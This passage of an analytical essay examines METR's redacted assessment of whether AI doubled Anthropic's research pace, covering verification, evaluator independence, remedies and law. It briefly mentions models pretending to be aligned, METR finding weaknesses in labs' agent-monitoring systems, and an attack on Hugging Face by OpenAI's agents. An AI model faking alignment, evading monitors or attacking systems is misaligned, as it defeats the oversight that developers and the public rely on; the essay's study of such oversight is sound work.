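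Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to copy and test them. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company employees do, could join the debate. Outsiders could also assess the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

The benefit to other companies is the part of Cotra's argument that is hardest to apply to acceleration. If Anthropic finds a better way to monitor its models, the world is probably safer when competitors copy it, but a description of how to do research twice as fast, if detailed enough to copy, would let them speed up too. The argument works much better for methods of measurement. A competitor could use Anthropic's method for estimating acceleration to check whether it was approaching a threshold itself, and knowing the method would not by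 itself make its research faster.

Her point about outside scientists fits the November assessment well. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence into a single picture, and more people with different backgrounds are most likely to help in such cases. But METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, so outsiders with only a selection of the data might settle on a conclusion that METR had already reached and abandoned.

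The argument about assessing evaluators is the strongest of the three. A careless team could have published much the same redacted report as a careful one, with an estimate of about 2, a wide range, and a note that most of the best evidence was missing. To tell them apart, a reader would need to see how the team got from the evidence to the estimate. METR's reputation helps, but a new evaluator would have none. A company that wanted lenient treatment could also cite METR's report as a precedent for withholding the evidence.

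Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some material to protect intellectual property. Her example of an acceptable compromise is METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. They published an appendix on their methods but withheld their prompts and code, and Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. The November report falls well short of this because most of the decisive evidence is missing.

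### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions partly by arguing that the missing evidence would give others a roadmap for going faster. This argument works only if the evidence contains something useful that competitors don't already know, and some of it probably does. A rival could use a list of the research tasks in which AI saves the most time, with the size of each saving, to decide where to use its own agents. But Anthropic let METR publish that AI was probably the main cause and that it mostly assists researchers. A rival can already learn from this that it should invest in AI assistance for its staff, so the roadmap argument can justify redacting only the details that would help a rival further.

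The argument for secrecy also weakens with time. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive believes, much of what gave Anthropic an advantage in October 2026 will be common knowledge within a year or so. In that case, the argument supports delaying publication, not permanent secrecy. McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of its decision, which leaves room for publishing later.

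The argument also doesn't apply equally to every reader. A legislator who reads the full report in confidence is unlikely to use it to train a competing model. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggests that the US Congress should want to see the full text and, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, that it should subpoena Anthropic. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and congressional committees have a reputation for leaking, but Anthropic already accepts the risk of a leak with METR.

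The public cannot test McCandlish's claim, because only someone who has read the deleted passages can say whether they amount to a roadmap. Apart from the METR staff on the project, everyone known to have read them works for Anthropic. The best available check on his defence would be a statement from METR's staff, as in March, on whether a given deletion protected a method.

McCandlish's agreement with METR is itself some evidence, because he has access to the missing material. His incentives are unclear, since a company about to sell shares may want investors to think it is moving fast and regulators to think it is in control. But he agreed with "many" of METR's conclusions without listing them, and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. His statement therefore supports the claim that AI is accelerating Anthropic's work more strongly than it supports the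 factor of 2.

### Relying on METR's judgement

METR's position lies between the other two. It published a verdict and said that readers could not fully check it. The alternative under its agreement with Anthropic was to publish less or nothing, which would have left the public to rely mainly on the company's own statements, such as its August claim that the factor was not yet 2 and the estimates of 1.5 or more in its system cards. Brinsa's complaint that the public "got the verdict without the evidence" is accurate for most of the evidence that METR considered decisive, though slightly unfair because METR did publish the benchmark result with its uncertainty.

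METR's admission is more serious because the evidence at Anthropic was open to several interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about how to weigh it. Readers therefore have to rely on the staff's judgment. If a company's records plainly showed that its models had improved twice as fast, readers would need to trust only that METR had read the numbers correctly and reported them truthfully.

Readers who cannot examine the evidence have to read METR's wording closely, and some news reports changed it. NDTV mentions the disagreement within the team but then reports that "the group" believed Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled, which presents a majority opinion as METR's collective view. ETV Bharat writes that the researchers found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. In a post printed in the same article, METR said only that it had seen no "convincing evidence" of significant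 bottlenecks that would take effect within 12 months, and it acknowledged that it might be missing some. Infobae did report that METR was not confident in this conclusion.

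## What outsiders can check, and what would let them check more

Nobody outside Anthropic and METR's project team can verify the whole November assessment. But readers can test some of its claims further than others, and some public evidence also bears on them.

### The claims one by one

The table sorts the assessment's main claims by whether a reader can recompute them, corroborate them in part, or only take them on trust.

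| Claim | What a reader can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of Anthropic's scores on its index | Recompute | METR's chart includes the unreleased models |
| Scores of the unreleased models | Take on trust | Outsiders cannot test these models |
| Smaller speed-up when all developers count | Corroborate in part | Most of the models are public, but many of the tests are not |
| Overall pace roughly doubled | Corroborate in part | The index agrees, but most of the decisive evidence is missing |
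| Training compute not the cause | Corroborate in part | A rough calculation excludes it as the whole cause, not as part of it |
| AI's share of the speed-up | Take on trust | METR's staff judged it from internal records |
| Large role for other causes in late 2025 | Corroborate in part | Anthropic had credited people with the gains in Mythos Preview |
| AI mostly assists and rarely works alone | Corroborate in part | Agents failed at open-ended research in an outside test |
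| Gains that staff reported | Take on trust | The polls' wording and response rate are missing |
| No bottleneck within 12 months | Take on trust for now | Anthropic redacted the analysis, but events will test it by late 2027 |
| Anthropic's public August report understated the pace | Corroborate in part | Passages of the private version are now public |

Only the growth rate falls in the first group, and checking it means repeating METR's arithmetic without testing the scores. A careful outsider could also get a much lower figure than 1.9 from the same chart without making a mistake. Brinsa explains that METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

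The dates also come from Anthropic. Brinsa calls the date a model became available to most of the company's employees one of the most useful in the assessment, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. If METR dated every model this way, it avoided the error of comparing older models' release dates with newer models' training dates. Outsiders know when Anthropic released a model but not when its staff began to use it.

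Outsiders may lack the data to check a model's training compute. *Over eight months of progress in two*, written in spring 2026, considers whether Mythos Preview used more compute than the trend would predict. If extra compute caused the jump, progress might have slowed again once compute returned to trend. The author could find no reliable compute estimates for recent models and relied on leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier, called Capybara, larger than the Opus models. METR could look up how much compute the model used in Anthropic's records.

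### Public signals of faster research

Outsiders can also look for the effects of faster research. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records have an advantage over benchmark scores because a company cannot train a model on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

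But these records are hard to interpret. Reports of security flaws may increase because more people are looking for flaws or because companies pay more for reports. The records also cover discoveries worldwide, so if one company's research doubled in pace while it kept its best models in-house, the total would hardly change. A surge in discoveries could also come from customers using models already on sale, and would then be weak evidence of how soon the next model was coming.

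Algorithms are the closest of the three fields to the work at Anthropic. In April, METR published a note on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. METR classified which contributions came from people and which from AI agents. Outsiders cannot do this for Anthropic's own algorithms, so the contest is a useful substitute. It probably overstates the agents' abilities, though, since training a small model quickly is the kind of well-specified problem that suits them.

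Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, it is harder to believe that AI was rapidly taking over research at OpenAI. His reading is weaker evidence about Anthropic, partly because it concerns a different company. METR also found mainly AI assistance at Anthropic, and researchers can find better ways to use a model as an assistant while its results on tasks it does alone stay flat.

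The combined revenue of the frontier companies has grown faster each year, but that doesn't by itself show an acceleration. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing about 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so the total sped up partly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Revenue depends on prices and marketing as well as on how good the models are.

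Anthropic has published how much code each person contributed in every quarter from spring 2021 to spring 2026. It says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding. Outsiders can plot these figures but can't count the code themselves, so the figures aren't independent of the company.

The public signals conflict. Anthropic's code counts point to a speed-up, Naam's reading points against one at OpenAI, and the growth in revenue has another explanation. None tracks Anthropic's research closely enough to confirm or overturn METR's estimate.

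### Why a real speed-up might not show outside

Outsiders can see a speed-up inside a company only when its products reach the public. The three newest models that The Indian Express lists had not been released when METR reported, so an outsider who plotted only released models would have missed the period in which METR thought AI was contributing most.

Outsiders eventually see the full speed-up if the delay between finishing a model and releasing it is constant, but a growing delay can hide much of it for longer. Suppose a company doubles its pace of progress on 1 January, when its newest public model is two months old. By the following 1 January the company has become more cautious, and its newest public model is six months old. Inside the company, the year has brought 24 months of progress at the old rate. The public models have advanced by only 14 months of progress, because they reflect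 two months at the old rate and six months at double that rate. Outsiders would measure an acceleration of about 1.17 times, and many would attribute it to noise.

As of late 2026, Anthropic has pushed its next model back to January, and OpenAI has withheld a model over safety concerns. Such delays may well make released models safer, but they also make them a worse guide to the pace of research. Releasing a weakened model, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's research abilities, also makes that pace harder to judge from released models.

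No one can use these explanations indefinitely. If Anthropic sustains twice its old pace and keeps releasing its best models, the released models must eventually rise above the old trend. At the baseline of 15.5 index points a year, a full year at double speed adds about 15 points beyond that trend. If Claude models released by the end of 2027 are still close to the old trend, METR's estimate was too high, the speed-up didn't last, or Anthropic is keeping its best models to itself. Outsiders would need help from someone inside the company to rule out the last possibility.

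Brinsa sees another problem with the delay. If a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen after an internal advance but before the company discloses it. By the time the public trend clearly shows a speed-up, the company may have trained another generation of models.

### How independent METR is

Until then, outsiders depend on METR for most of what they know, so it matters how free METR was to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

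Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the standard Anthropic has set for evaluators. Anthropic wants them to have enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. It also wants them to be financially and operationally independent of the company, to have access to training and safeguards as well as the models, and to be free to publish their observations without prior restrictions.

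METR's November assessment meets most of this standard but not the last part, because Anthropic's right to redact was a prior restriction on publication. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers to prepare some of the data, which slightly weakens its operational independence.

METR's finances support the case for its independence. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that the organisation had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. With that much money from donors, it could keep operating if it fell out with any one company. It also has partners outside the industry. METR's *Featured Research* mentions a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Governments would have less use for METR if it became known for doing companies favours.

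Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the free tokens it received from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. The tokens are a benefit, but METR would not need to do whatever it took to keep them, because tokens, unlike Anthropic's training records, are available for any customer to buy.

METR's track record is stronger evidence. It called the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report inadequate months before Anthropic opened its records for the autumn assessment. METR also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and publicly reported finding several new weaknesses. One of its employees did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, and they also reported new weaknesses. Both companies kept working with METR afterwards, so it hasn't lost access for its criticism so far.

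Reuters reports, in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that experts are concerned about the outside evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI select them. Selection can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five competent organisations would reach estimates of 1.4, 1.7, 2, 2.3 and 2.6 from the same records. A company that could guess which one would give the lowest estimate could invite it and get an honest report of 1.4. Anthropic's choice of METR, a known critic, is some evidence that it wasn't doing this. But the public can't see which other organisations Anthropic considered, and future companies might choose differently.

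METR's dependence on access is harder to dismiss. It plans to spend part of its new funding on tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and it can hardly do that well without data from the companies. Its ties to Anthropic had also multiplied by October. During the eleven weeks of the assessment, METR published a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release, published a review of another part of the August Risk Report, and placed six employees inside the company. A dispute over the acceleration report could have put all of that work at risk. METR has admitted that in its earlier pilot with four companies, the need for good relations affected what it contested and left out.

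METR could also be biased in the opposite direction, because an organisation that raises money to study dangerous acceleration has some reason to find it. Its staff began the project expecting no substantial acceleration, which counts against this worry, and they reported the lower estimate of 1.4 alongside their main one.

Independent evaluators are of limited use if there are too few of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision. He says large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, whereas six people at an AI company will struggle just to keep up with the documents. The November team was smaller still, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Rotation also gives examiners less reason to stay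 friendly with the company they examine. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the arrangement and hopes other companies will copy it. Both were commenting on the embedded team, not on the acceleration assessment.

On balance, readers have good reason to think that METR's staff believe its published conclusions. They have less reason to assume that METR would have withdrawn or protested loudly if Anthropic had refused an important request. METR's statements are therefore stronger evidence about the records it saw than about whether it saw enough of them.

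### What different remedies would verify

A second evaluator with the same data would test METR's judgement, which is the part of the assessment that readers can check least. METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, so another team might well reach a different figure. An estimate of 1.3 would show that the evidence doesn't settle the question, while another estimate of about 2 would mean that most of the remaining doubt concerned the data. The check would work best if the second team committed to an estimate before seeing METR's, and if someone other than Anthropic's management chose the team. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can already request outside reviews of Risk Reports and might also choose this team.

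A second team wouldn't catch an error in the records if both teams used the same figures prepared by Anthropic staff. Adding a team would also give more people access to Anthropic's secrets. Companies have some reason to worry about this. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

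Standard published metrics would let outsiders test METR's explanation of the speed-up without seeing its full argument. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and consider three of them relatively straightforward for companies to track:

- the number of researchers, which would show whether hiring could explain much of a speed-up;
- the distribution of compute between uses, which could show whether experiments had received a larger share;
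- the capital share, meaning how much of the research budget goes to things like computing and not to people, which should rise if AI takes over researchers' work.

Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how researchers divide their time. This would help evaluators estimate acceleration from uplift, because the conversion depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. They stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics are most useful together. For example, a rising capital share could mean that chips had become more expensive. If the number of researchers stayed level and they spent less time coding, automation would be a more likely explanation.

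Chan and colleagues think outside researchers could start without the companies' help by estimating headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources. The estimates would be rough, but they could be compared with a company's own figures. The same metrics could also show whether safety research was speeding up as much as capabilities research, which matters a great deal for the risks. METR's headline findings about Anthropic don't address this.

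Chan and colleagues suggest reporting sensitive metrics as industry-wide totals, but totals protect secrets poorly when an industry has few companies. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Totals also obscure what METR tried to measure. If one of four equally large companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only 25%.

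Anthropic could agree to publish the redacted passages after, say, 18 months, when competitors would probably have found many of the same methods. Outsiders could then check nearly everything METR wrote. That would be too late for decisions governments have to make now, but evaluators and companies would have a reason to be careful, knowing that readers would one day compare the deleted text with the public conclusions. In the meantime, METR could publish a cryptographic hash of its full report, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but readers could later use it to confirm that they were seeing the original.

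Fixing the methods in advance would address the wide range of benchmark estimates. METR could state now which date it will treat as the break, which models it will include, how it will date them and what it will assume about task difficulty. If it then applied those rules to the models of 2027, readers would know that neither METR nor Anthropic had picked the analysis after seeing the result. This would require almost nothing from a company, since the rules contain no secrets. But it wouldn't show that the scores were accurate, and the rules could still turn out to be bad.

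Disclosing the full text to a regulator or legislature would let that body check whether the secrecy was justified, without depending on the company's invitation. Evaluators have checked this only occasionally. METR did so in March but not in November. In its updated review of the February Risk Report, METR also stated that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

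Unlike an evaluator, a legislature can compel a company to produce documents, but it has fewer people who could interpret records of algorithmic efficiency. Members of Congress might therefore need METR's staff to explain the report whose conclusions they wanted to check. Such contact has some precedent, since METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

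A second evaluator would help most with METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up is due to AI, because that estimate depends on judgement. For the claims about compute and hiring, publishing metrics would take less effort than bringing in a second evaluator and would let anyone check the claims.

### Whether any law reaches this evidence

All these remedies currently depend largely on the companies' consent. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have rules on frontier AI, and Kodama, Chen and Xu of METR have written a guide to the main ones for laboratory staff. None of these rules gives the public a right to evidence about acceleration.

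Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits from 2028, comes closest to requiring an outside check of acceleration at a company. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety policy might have to examine acceleration at Anthropic, whose policy includes a threshold for it, but might have no reason to do so at a company whose policy has no such threshold. By 2028, whether Anthropic doubled its pace in 2026 will also be mainly of historical interest.

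California's registry of AI auditors could help the public judge an evaluator's qualifications and interests, but a registered auditor can see a company's records only if the company agrees or another law requires it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could mention acceleration if the company considers it relevant to the risk, but the law doesn't require the company to measure the pace of its research or hand over the underlying data.

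SB 53 also covers redactions. If a developer removes information from a document the law requires it to publish, it must describe the nature of the redaction, justify it as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. This rule would have suited the November assessment, but it applies to the developer's own documents, not to an outside evaluator's report.

The EU has the strongest powers of access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act by demanding information from the provider of a general-purpose model, and by having its AI Office or independent experts evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. But these powers concern particular models and their risks, not how fast a company improves them. The Act also largely exempts research and development on models not yet on the market. Anthropic's unreleased models, which supplied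 the newest and most informative points in METR's trend, may therefore lie outside these powers until the company sells them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to more of the industry, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have all signed it. UA.News describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The assessments OpenAI has linked to it don't cover research acceleration.

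The most specific legal disclosure about acceleration so far was made under US securities law. In its November filings, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven progress. The law makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions in a share prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be accurate. But investors received only the conclusion, without data to test it.
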